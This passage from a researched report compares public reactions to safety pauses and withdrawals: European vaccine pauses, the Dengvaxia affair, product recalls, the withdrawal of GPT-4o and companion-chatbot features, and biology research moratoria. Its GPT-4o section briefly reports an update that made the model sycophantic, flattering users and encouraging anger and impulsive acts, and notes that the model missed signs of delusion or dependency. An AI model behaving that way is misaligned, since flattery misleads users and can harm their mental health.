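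Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, compared 19 countries that paused the vaccine with nine that did not. They measured the change in vaccination in each group, which allows for different starting levels, and adjusted for vaccine supplies.

| Uptake | Estimated effect of pausing, in percentage points | P-value |
|---|---|---|
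| Any Covid vaccine, first dose | −0.52 | 0.86 |
| Any Covid vaccine, both doses | −1.49 | 0.39 |
| AstraZeneca, first dose | +0.56 | 0.56 |
| AstraZeneca, both doses | −0.07 | 0.51 |

None of these effects is statistically significant. But a P-value of 0.86 for an effect of half a point implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so the study could have missed a fall of several points in first doses of all vaccines. Its estimate for the AstraZeneca vaccine is more precise, though few Europeans in either group of countries received it.

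In surveys in mid-March, people in France, Germany, Spain and Italy were more likely to call the vaccine unsafe than safe, which had not been true in earlier polls. Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden (2022), in *Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?*, found that willingness to get vaccinated was falling sharply in and around Luxembourg before the EMA's statement. By comparing people who answered just before the statement with people who answered just after it, they found that it restored much of the lost willingness. Research cited in *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* found that the suspension in Italy led people to switch to Pfizer's vaccine, especially in regions where they had searched Google more often for side effects.

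These findings can be reconciled. The fall in willingness around Luxembourg lasted only a few weeks, while Jain and Lorgelly followed vaccination into May. Vaccines were scarce in Europe that spring, so when one person refused a dose, someone else in the queue usually took it. People in countries that did not pause had also heard about the clots, so Jain and Lorgelly measured only what a government's pause added to the effect of the news. That addition may have been very small even if the news itself did a lot of damage.

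They also left out Denmark and Norway, where the pause in using the AstraZeneca vaccine became permanent. Denmark dropped the vaccine in April but had ordered plenty of others, and by the autumn it still had one of Europe's higher vaccination rates.

There were reasons both for and against the pauses. Covid was killing more than 2,000 people a day in the European Union, so even a week's delay for people waiting for a dose could lead to deaths. But in April the EMA concluded that the vaccine probably did cause very rare clots with low platelets, and many countries then restricted it to older people, who had more to gain from it. Jain and Lorgelly conclude that regulators should not abandon their usual safety procedures just because they fear losing public confidence. Their evidence supports this for pauses of about a week, but is of little use for judging longer ones.

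### The dengue vaccine in the Philippines

In the Philippines, a warning led to one of the largest recorded falls in confidence in vaccines, even though a warning might seem the least provocative choice because it takes nothing away from anyone.

In April 2016 the Philippine government began giving Dengvaxia, a new vaccine against dengue fever, to schoolchildren aged 9 to 14. Nearly 850,000 children had received it when its maker, Sanofi Pasteur, announced in November 2017 that it could make dengue worse in people who had not had the disease before vaccination. Sanofi estimated that over five years the vaccine would cause about five extra hospital admissions per 1,000 children who had never had dengue, and prevent about 15 per 1,000 who had.

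Most children in the affected regions had probably been infected already. If 85% had been, the vaccine prevented about 13 hospital admissions for every 1,000 children and caused fewer than one. But few parents knew whether their own child had been infected before the vaccination, and nobody could undo it. Doctors had also publicly warned of this danger before the programme had got far, so parents had good reason to ask why the government had gone ahead.

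The Philippine government suspended its dengue vaccination programme after an announcement about the vaccine. Vaccination had begun under the previous president, shortly before an election, and the scandal broke under the next. Politicians held hearings, and the public attorney's office examined the bodies of children who had died and blamed the vaccine, often against the view of medical experts. According to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Dramatic drop in public confidence after Philippines dengue vaccine controversy*, other countries responded to the same announcement by changing their guidelines and labels.

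Heidi Larson and colleagues had asked Filipinos about vaccines in 2015, and in 2018 they surveyed 1,500 people with the same questions.

| Statement | Strongly agreed, 2015 | Strongly agreed, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines are important | 93% | 32% |
| Vaccines are safe | 82% | 21% |
| Vaccines are effective | 82% | 22% |

These figures count only people who agreed strongly, so someone who moved to a milder form of agreement adds to the fall but may still vaccinate their children. Other events in the three years between the surveys could also have changed people's minds.

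Larson called Sanofi's announcement "a spark that fuelled the flames of underlying political ferment". This seems right, since the same announcement did much less damage in other countries. But few of them had given the vaccine to so many children, so politics may not be the only reason it did more damage in the Philippines.

Vaccination rates also fell, and outbreaks of measles and polio followed, according to *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance*. The controversy was only one cause. A report by the World Health Organization and UNICEF, quoted in *Philippine disease outbreaks linked to vaccine fear*, attributed the decline in polio vaccination partly to doubts after the Dengvaxia affair and partly to problems delivering vaccines to remote areas. *Misinformation, infighting, backlash, and an ‘endless’ recovery* adds that the country's health workers were too few and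 overloaded. Coverage of some childhood vaccines was already slipping before November 2017.

*Fear, Mistrust, and Vaccine Hesitancy*, based on research in urban and rural communities, found that frontline health workers, who had made none of the decisions, bore the brunt of the mistrust. *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake* reports that confidence later recovered somewhat, but not to its 2015 level. At a later dengue conference, the physician Hoe Nam Leong said that the affair had also reduced Covid vaccination in the Philippines and several other Southeast Asian countries (*Proceedings of the second annual dengue endgame summit*).

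### Recalls that people ignore

The law that abolished the seat-belt interlock in 1974 also required car manufacturers to repair safety defects for free. Hardly anyone protests these recalls, but millions of people ignore them.

NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) covers recalls from 2010 to 2022. After five quarters, owners had brought in 61% of the vehicles that the major manufacturers had recalled. The rate was lowest for recalls issued in 2015, at 52%, and highest for those issued in 2022, at 69%. NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* for 2025 includes some recalls still at 0% after two years and others at 100%.

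Two of the best predictors of whether owners complete a recall repair are the vehicle's age and how long they have to wait for the repair. When the oldest vehicle in a recall is no more than three years old, the completion rate is about 84%. Owners of older cars visit dealers less often, and the manufacturer may not know who they are. The rate is roughly 80% when a repair is available within 60 days, but falls to about 50% when owners have to wait a year. NHTSA suggests that some owners become frustrated or lose interest when they find that no repair is available. Some of the owners who seem indifferent may therefore have tried to get the repair and been unable to.

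Car owners do not always respond to a recall, even when the defect can kill them. Air bags made by Takata could explode and spray metal fragments at the driver. After five quarters, Mercedes-Benz had repaired only 12% of its cars in the Takata recalls, compared with 70% in its other recalls, though many of the Takata cars were old and replacement parts were scarce. Repair rates have since improved, after NHTSA coordinated the supply of parts and manufacturers tried harder to reach owners.

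People respond even less to recalls of ordinary consumer goods. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) gives an overall correction rate of 65% for 865 recalls in its *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018), but that includes goods still in factories, warehouses and shops, which are much easier to recover. *Recall Reality* (2024), by the advocacy group Kids In Danger, found that companies had corrected on average only 22% of recalled children's products that families had already bought. The group could use only 34 of the 96 recall reports it requested, and companies had kept the data secret for many of the largest recalls. Public Interest Network's *Too Much to Recall* (2024) cites an estimate that consumers return or discard only 6% to 10% of recalled products.

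These rates probably make people look more careless than they are. The US Government Accountability Office notes that people may throw away a cheap product, which does not count as a correction. The CPSC adds that some people keep using a product but change how they use it. In the 32 recalls it studied, about a quarter of the consumers thought to be using the product contacted the company.

Others never hear about the recall, do not care, or find claiming a refund too much trouble. This can be fatal. Fisher-Price recalled 4.7 million Rock 'n Play infant sleepers in 2019 after more than 30 babies had died in them, and at least eight more died in them afterwards.

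According to Williams, writing to people or phoning them works better than a general announcement, but a company can only do this if it knows who bought the product. A ban would not help much with dangerous products that are already in people's homes.

### Why some measures survived

The four kinds of action do not reliably predict how the public reacts. A warning caused uproar in the Philippines, while pauses in Europe and the United States did less damage than many people feared. Some features of the situation seem to matter more than the kind of action.

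| Measure | Was there a good substitute? | Did people know when it would end? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alosetron withdrawal, 2000 | Not for many patients | No | Returned with restrictions after 18 months |
| Natalizumab withdrawal, 2005 | Only less effective drugs | No | Returned with restrictions after 16 months |
| Seat-belt interlock, 1973 | No, for buyers of new cars | No, only "until air bags" | Congress abolished it |
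| Saccharin ban, 1977 | No | No | Congress blocked it |
| Johnson & Johnson pause, 2021 | Yes, two other vaccines | Roughly, "a matter of days" | Ended after ten days |
| AstraZeneca pauses, 2021 | Yes, but in short supply | Roughly, after the EMA's review | Most countries resumed within about two weeks |

The evidence is strongest for the effect of having substitutes. When the FDA banned cyclamate in 1969, people could switch to saccharin, and Congress let the ban stand. When it tried to ban saccharin under the same law eight years later, people had no other sweetener to switch to. Drugs show a similar pattern. In 2001 Bayer withdrew cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug, after reports of 31 deaths in the United States. Patients could take another drug of the same type, and they did not campaign for cerivastatin as others had for alosetron. If the danger is not urgent, it may be worth delaying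 a withdrawal when the authority can arrange a substitute first.

The size of each person's loss is a poorer guide to whether a measure will be defeated. Without alosetron, some patients could no longer lead a normal life, while the interlock delayed drivers by a few seconds. But the interlock annoyed millions of people every day, and a small loss for many voters can defeat a measure as surely as a large loss for a few patients. Patients who wanted natalizumab could also argue that the risk was theirs to take, which is a harder argument to make for refusing a Covid vaccine.

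Letting people decide whether to take a risk gives them less reason to complain of paternalism. Returning alosetron and natalizumab to the market with restrictions ended most of the conflict over them. This approach only works if people know enough to choose and can still act on what they know. Parents of children who had received Dengvaxia met neither condition, because they got the information after the injection. Owners of recalled cars can choose freely, and about four in ten leave the defect unrepaired, including some who carry strangers as passengers.

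An end date probably makes a measure easier to bear, but the cases here cannot prove it, because the pauses with a foreseeable end were also the shortest and gave opponents little time to organise. The paused Covid vaccines also had substitutes. An end date can mean little if whoever sets it can keep moving it, as Congress did for 14 years with its 18-month bar on restricting saccharin.

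## Withdrawing an AI model or feature from its users

ChatGPT's users cannot ignore the withdrawal of a model the way car owners can ignore a recall, because the model runs on OpenAI's computers. The company can replace it overnight for everybody with a different model in the same window.

Withdrawing an AI model or feature removes the problem of people ignoring a recall but creates others. A provider can bring an old model back almost as easily as it removed it, so users who protest can realistically hope to win. Some users also care about a model's manner as much as its abilities, so a replacement companion has to seem like the same companion. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, asked 120 users of the companion app Replika how much they would mourn losing various things. Replika averaged 64 out of 100, below a pet at 75 but above a favourite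 car, app or brand. The participants came from Replika's own online communities, so they were probably unusually devoted.

### GPT-4o, from April 2025 to February 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. It later withdrew the model or changed access to it several times, and only some of those decisions were about safety.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Three days later the company began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, gave safety reasons for the reversal. The update had encouraged anger and impulsive behaviour, and the company was concerned about users' mental health and over-reliance on the model. Expert testers had thought the update felt slightly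 off, but OpenAI released it because the small group of users who tried the update liked it.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) does not list this rollback among the major disputes over access to GPT-4o. Users had the update for only a few days before they got back the version they were used to.

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT, with no transition period. Old conversations reopened with GPT-5. According to Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, one aim was to spare users a confusing menu of models. OpenAI had admitted a few days earlier that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, but the release notes Willison quotes give no safety reason for the removal. At the launch, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy, which probably made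 users less willing to accept the change.

The next day Altman said Plus subscribers would get GPT-4o back. By 12 August all paying users could select it, and he promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes him as saying it was a mistake to suddenly remove models people depended on in their work. OpenAI brought the model back because users wanted it, not because it had resolved its concern about delusion and dependency.

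The next change was the clearest safety-motivated intervention of the series. On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which takes longer to work out its answer, even if the user had chosen a different model. The company said its tests showed that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently. After users reacted strongly, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained the system in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced. Turley said ChatGPT would tell people which model was active "when asked". Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that Altman had said in August that the company would start displaying which model was in use. Under Turley's system, a person could select GPT-4o, write about something painful and get an answer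 from another model without realising it.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models had more of the warmth people had missed, that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that retiring old models let it focus on those most people used. It gave no safety reason, although according to Wu a member of its technical staff had called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" online the previous November. Some users could therefore suspect that OpenAI was citing usage figures to hide a safety decision, and others that its earlier talk of safety had been an excuse to drop an old product.

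The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people wanted the model, because only paying users had been able to choose it since August. Fifteen days is also hardly plenty of notice. Business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in chatbots they had customised until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Anyone who had moved to GPT-5.1, one of the models OpenAI recommended for its improved personality, had to move again on 11 March, when OpenAI retired it too.

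### Who protested, and how many

The protest took its name from the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and found that about 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. More than half fitted none of the study's ten categories.

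Lai also looked for a link between losing a choice and demanding rights. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. In the 31 posts with the most coercive wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", the share was 51.6%. Posts about lost choice were not significantly more likely to express grief. The result suggests that OpenAI would have faced fewer demands about rights if it had kept GPT-4o available. But the evidence comes from matching words within the same posts, and somebody who writes "forced" is already complaining about power.

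Wu collected a much larger set of 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and classified them with GPT-4o mini, another OpenAI model. About 40% of the posts clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| The model's style and the quality of its answers | 31% |
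| Users' rights or the fairness of the decision | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal help and shared history | 11% |

A post could count under two reasons. Among posts with a specific demand, the demand was for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility in 46%, for access to GPT-4o in 42%, and for compensation or a similar remedy in 1%. Wu has checked the classification of reasons on a sample of 200 posts but has not yet checked the classification of demands, so the figures for demands are less certain.

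Both samples include only people who cared enough to post. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, so Wu's 6,270 accounts equal about 1 in 110,000 of them. But most of those users had no reason to protest. If the 0.1% that OpenAI gave for users still choosing GPT-4o means roughly 700,000 people, the accounts equal about 0.9% of that group.

The true number of protesters was certainly higher, because Wu left out replies and people who protested elsewhere or without the hashtag. Platformer reports that one angry Reddit post got 10,000 upvotes. If ten times as many people protested as Wu counted, they would be less than 0.01% of all users, but about 9% of the people who had kept choosing the model. OpenAI, looking at all users, and a GPT-4o user, looking at the people affected, could therefore reasonably disagree about whether many people objected.

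### Replika and Character.AI

Replika's makers had withdrawn a feature two years earlier, for a clearer safety reason. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the app to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company strengthened its age checks but also removed erotic role-play for all users worldwide, including adults who had paid for it. Companions that had flirted the day before now answered "let's change the subject". Users did not know why this had happened or how long it would last, and moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention services.

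De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. After the change, negative posts rose from an average of about 23 a day to 141. Posts with words suggesting mental health problems rose from 4 to 63 (from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total), and posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321. No similar shift occurred at the same time in 2022 or after another Replika update. People in distress may have been more likely to post, so these figures are better evidence that the change upset some users than of how many it upset.

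On 24 March the company let people who had joined before February return to their old companions. Exempting them from the change at the start would have been better. If the danger was that children could reach sexual content, the company had no obvious safety reason to take it away from adults whose age it had checked.

Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, restricted only minors. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, a change affecting about a tenth of its 20 million users. According to *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025), the company faced several lawsuits accusing it of endangering children. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), the company cited news reports and regulators' questions about how such chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls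 work perfectly".

Before Character.AI banned minors from open-ended chat, it limited them to two hours a day. It also consulted teenagers through a nonprofit and apologised to its young users, as Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* reports. On the final day it launched interactive stories as a substitute, according to *Character.AI will offer interactive ‘Stories’ to kids instead of open-ended chat* (Silberling, 2025). Many teenagers were upset, but the ban took effect on schedule. They had much less power than Replika's subscribers, and parents and politicians largely supported the company. Mill also exempted children from his objection to protecting people against their will.

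Users of these apps also get angry about changes other than safety measures. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes a revolt in which users complained about advertisements and having fewer models to choose from, as well as guardrails.

### Whether distress proves dependence

Some people think the distress confirms that the provider was right, because users who grieve for a chatbot had come to depend on it, and that dependence was the danger. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. The sycophantic update partly supports this argument. Users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI thinks training on users' thumbs-up ratings helped make it sycophantic, so a model's popularity is poor evidence that it is good for people.

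If a provider treats users' protests as proof of dependence and their silence as consent, no reaction could show that the provider was wrong to withdraw the model or feature. Patients also campaigned for the return of the withdrawn drug alosetron, and their distress was mostly evidence that it had helped them.

Distress can still be evidence of a harmful attachment, but its strength as evidence depends on how people without one would react. Suppose a provider thinks there is a 20% chance that a user's attachment is harmful. If 80% of harmfully attached users would protest and 60% of other users would too, a protest raises that chance only to 25%. A provider that counts protest as evidence of dependence must also count silence as evidence against it, and in this example silence lowers the chance to 11%.

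Dependence also cannot explain all the objections. Some posters in Lai's study had built GPT-4o into their work, and others objected to how OpenAI had made the decision. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, describes users who supported limits for minors but thought sudden, total restrictions did harm. Calling such people addicts is likely to give them another grievance. In 13% of the posts containing a demand in Wu's sample, the writer objected to portrayals of users as deluded, addicted or fake.

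A better test would be to follow users for several months and check whether they were sleeping better or seeing more of their friends, but none of these studies did. If users are dependent, that is a reason to withdraw a model gradually. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed Character.AI's ban but warned that teenagers who lost their chatbots too quickly might be at risk of self-harm or suicide, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids in Wake of Chatbot*.

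### What a provider can offer

The simplest thing to offer is notice.

| Withdrawal | Notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Replika's erotic role-play, 2023 | None | Returned for existing users after seven weeks |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | None | Return announced the next day |
| Character.AI's chat for minors, 2025 | 27 days | Went ahead |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | 15 days | Went ahead |

The two withdrawals without notice failed and the two with notice held, but four cases are too few to show that notice made the difference. Other factors may explain the outcomes, since far fewer people were using GPT-4o by February 2026 and Character.AI's ban applied only to minors. Even with notice, GPT-4o's users in Wu's sample posted most around the final retirement. OpenAI has since given some other models longer notice. In May 2026, its *Model Release Notes* announced a 30-day sunset period for GPT-4.5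 and a 90-day period for o3, an older reasoning model.

A transition period lets people try the replacement while they still have the original. GPT-4o's users had about six months between its return and its retirement, although OpenAI had not planned this. Use of the model fell, but nobody outside the company can tell how many people came to like the newer models and how many left. Robbie Torney of the nonprofit Common Sense Media wanted Character.AI to reduce users' hours more slowly. That sounds sensible, but nobody seems to have compared fast and slow reductions.

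An opt-out for adults is the measure with the best evidence. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of AI companions to imagine an update to their app. About half imagined that the update had made their companion cold towards them. In that group, those who could return to the old version scored 39 out of 100 for mourning, compared with 51 for those who could not. But among people told that their companion had not changed, the same option raised the score from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden change. Reactions to a real update may be stronger.

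An opt-out has a safety drawback because the most attached users are the most likely to take it. An opt-out suits a measure meant to protect children, as at Replika, better than one meant to protect adults from dependence. It also requires a reliable way to tell adults from children. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* reports that Character.AI at first estimated users' ages from the kinds of characters they chose to chat with.

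Providers can also let people keep their conversations. Character.AI gave teenagers time to download theirs and left old chats readable after the ban. Lai cites research on the closure of another companion app, Soulmate, in which some users tried to recreate their companions on other services. Saved conversations might help them do that. They would help less when a user sees the companion as inseparable from the model, as in the case of the GPT-4o user who wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," about a companion.

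Support for distressed users costs little, but there is almost no evidence on whether it works. Character.AI worked with the organisations Koko and ThroughLine to help at-risk users find support. The day before the cut-off, the California Department of Public Health's *State Highlights Mental Health Resources for California Youth* (2025) listed helplines and free counselling services. Such a list is more useful if it reaches people before they lose the chatbot, especially since many parents did not know their children were using one.

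Providers could learn much more than outside researchers can, because they can change a model for some users and not for others. OpenAI tried its sycophantic update on a small group before releasing it. A company could test a withdrawal the same way, giving some users two weeks' notice and others three months, and later asking both groups how they were coping. The users who got two weeks would have a fair complaint when they found out that others had been given longer.

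## Research moratoria in biology

A research moratorium usually restricts scientists to protect other people, whereas the people who lost GPT-4o when OpenAI removed it were also the ones who might have come to depend on it too much. The scientists tend to understand the danger better than anyone who might order them to stop, so their support is valuable and their opposition is hard to answer.

The main halts since 1974 differ in who called them, what they covered, how they would end and who felt bound by them.

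| Halt | Who called it | What it covered | How it would end | Who was bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Eleven scientists | Two types of experiment | After an international conference | Nobody formally, but laboratories complied |
| Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976 | City council | The more dangerous recombinant DNA work | After three months, later extended | Laboratories in the city |
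| Bird flu, 2012 | 39 flu researchers | Experiments that could make one virus spread more easily | After 60 days, in practice about a year | The signers |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | US government | Some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS | With a new policy, no date | Federally funded researchers |
| Heritable genome editing, 2015 | Organisers of a summit | Pregnancies from edited embryos | With proof of safety and "broad societal consensus" | Nobody formally |
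| Mirror life, 2024 | 38 scientists | Creating mirror organisms | With strong evidence of safety | Nobody formally |
| Gain-of-function research, 2025 | US president | Potentially dangerous work on any pathogen | With new rules and a review body | Federally funded researchers |

### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

In the early 1970s biochemists learned to join DNA from different species, and called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University was working with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in laboratory animals. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that the new molecules might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories and human intestines. Berg had not planned to put them into *E. coli*, but he could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he held off, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies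 and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had given *E. coli* a working gene for antibiotic resistance. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the dangers, and the academy turned to Berg. In a July 1974 letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to join them in postponing two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They advised only caution for experiments that put other animal DNA into bacteria.

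Berg and colleagues admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. They also proposed an international meeting early the next year to review the evidence, so other scientists could see roughly when the question would be reconsidered.

Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine describes the moratorium as universally observed. Nobody inspected the laboratories, so this is hard to verify, though no violation became well known. Compliance was easier than it would be today because few laboratories had mastered the technique. The signers, who included Cohen and Boyer, were also giving up experiments of their own, so scientists who complied had little reason to fear that the signers would use the halt to get ahead.

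In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with a few lawyers and 16 journalists. After four days most of the scientists agreed that recombinant DNA research should resume, with precautions that matched the danger of each experiment, but that a few experiments should still wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, used their recommendations to write guidelines and released them in June 1976. The guidelines graded laboratories from P1, which needed only ordinary good practice, to P4, which needed airlocks and showers. P3 laboratories had to keep their air pressure low so that air would flow inward. A separate scale graded the bacteria. Its EK2 level required strains so weak that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

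The scientists who asked for the halt made the decision largely on their own. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes a letter that Kenneth Quade, a citizen from Wisconsin, sent Berg shortly before the conference. Quade reminded Berg that several scientists and ethicists had already urged the public to discuss the moral and political implications of genetic engineering.

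The organisers left human genetic engineering and biological weapons off the agenda. This probably helped the participants reach agreement in four days, but it excluded the questions that some outsiders cared about most. The Harvard geneticist George Church, who worked on recombinant DNA in the 1970s, later said that the debate had almost completely ignored bioterrorism.

In the scientists' defence, they published their concerns before any accident and let reporters watch them argue. Within a few years, researchers learned from experience that the dangers were minimal, but the 1974 warning was still reasonable, because nobody could have known this without doing some of the experiments.

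### The citizens' panel in Cambridge

In June 1976, while Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, a local newspaper ran a cover story headlined "Biohazards at Harvard." The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, disliked the university and had once proposed paving Harvard Yard as a car park. He called a public hearing, held on the day NIH released its guidelines. In MIT's recording of the hearing, *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), he tells the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room were laypeople.

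The council then voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 work, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. Less dangerous experiments could continue. The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board.

Sullivan explained his choice of members in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). Some people wanted a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but he thought the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. Others wanted a panel of biologists. Sullivan objected that the dispute had started among scientists, so it would be very hard to find knowledgeable ones without a settled view. He therefore chose residents from different parts of the city, none of whom did this kind of research. They included a structural engineer, a nun who worked at a hospital, a public health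 nurse, a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases and a former mayor, Daniel Hayes, who became chairman.

The panel could hire scientific consultants and ask for reports from the universities' own safety committees. According to Cambridge Day, its members met twice a week for four months and heard both sides as a jury would. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that they listened to at least 35 people for 75 hours and deliberated for another 25. Scientists set up stalls in the street and showed council representatives around their laboratories. The scientists might have made less effort if their work had been going ahead anyway.

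In January 1977 the panel unanimously recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH guidelines, with some additions. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* describes the most important addition, a requirement to use the weakened EK2 bacteria in all P3 experiments. The city's final rules also put representatives of laboratory technicians on the safety committees and required safety training for the people doing the work. Vellucci wanted to extend the ban by 90 days but got only 30. In February he and the rest of the council voted for a law based on almost all of the panel's recommendations.

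The best evidence that people saw the process as legitimate comes from George Wald, a Nobel laureate at Harvard who opposed the research. The panel decided against him, and he still opposed the research on the night of the verdict, but he said the panel had "exercised sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, also praised the panel, though he thought its rules for P3 laboratories were strict enough for P4, the next containment level up.

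The panel gave the scientists nearly everything they wanted, so its verdict was easy for them to praise. The halt also affected Harvard very little, because its P3 laboratories would not be ready until May or June. MIT had some ready and was affected more by the delay, which The Press' *One city's concern* (1977) puts at seven months. Nobody knows whether the biologists would have accepted a permanent ban from the same panel or moved their experiments to another city.

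*Asilomar Goes Underground* argues that the lasting effect was to treat the hazards of this research as a matter of urban public health rather than national research policy. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so its local rules evidently did not drive the industry away.

### Two pauses in gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new properties. The controversial kind may make a pathogen spread more easily or do more harm. Researchers usually do it in the hope of learning which natural strains to watch or how to design vaccines.

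In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, though it rarely passed from one person to another. A US advisory board on biosecurity asked the researchers and the journals to leave some details out of their papers.

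In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced they would pause such experiments for 60 days. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and to let governments and others discuss it. The advisory board later accepted revised versions of the papers, and both appeared that year. But governments took longer than 60 days to write their rules, and the researchers did not end the pause until January 2013. Even then, they said work should not resume in countries, such as the United States, that had not settled their conditions for it.

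The next halt followed a series of accidents in 2014, mostly at US government laboratories. Dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have come into contact with live anthrax, and forgotten vials of smallpox turned up on the NIH campus. That summer a group of scientists, including the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and named themselves the Cambridge Working Group. They wanted researchers to stop creating potential pandemic pathogens until someone had objectively assessed the risks and benefits, and they recommended Asilomar as a model. A rival group, Scientists for Science, whose members included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that laboratories could do the work safely and already had to follow extensive rules.

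On 17 October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible, as NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) announced. It also encouraged researchers who already had funding to stop such experiments voluntarily.

NIH wrote to the leaders of 18 projects that the pause might affect. A question-and-answer sheet from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, said the number could change as officials learned the details. The letters left some researchers unsure what the pause covered. According to the biosecurity board's minutes (NSABB, 2014), officials had to send every recipient a second letter explaining that they had not meant to include certain virus samples. The total eventually reached 21, according to Discover. NIH exempted ten of these projects,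 five on influenza and five on MERS, so about half of the stopped projects resumed before the pause ended.

The government had promised to end the pause when it had a new policy, but had set no date. It commissioned a long study of the risks and benefits, the biosecurity board made its recommendations in 2016, and the pause ended in December 2017. From then on, a committee at the health department had to review any project likely to create a more dangerous version of a potential pandemic pathogen before the department would fund it. ASPR's *Research Reviews* lists only four projects that went to the committee by 2024, including two that the pause had interrupted. Critics complained that the committee worked in secret and that agency staff sent it too few projects.

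### Why flu researchers accepted one pause and resented the other

The flu researchers who paused their work in 2012 set the terms themselves. They limited the pause to one virus and a short period, and announced that they would use the time to defend their research. Fouchier and Kawaoka had also already finished the experiments that caused the controversy. In 2014, researchers learned by letter that their funding was in doubt because of accidents that had mostly happened in other laboratories. Some of them were trying to develop an animal model of MERS, which was killing people at the time, so they had good reason to want a quick decision on their funding.

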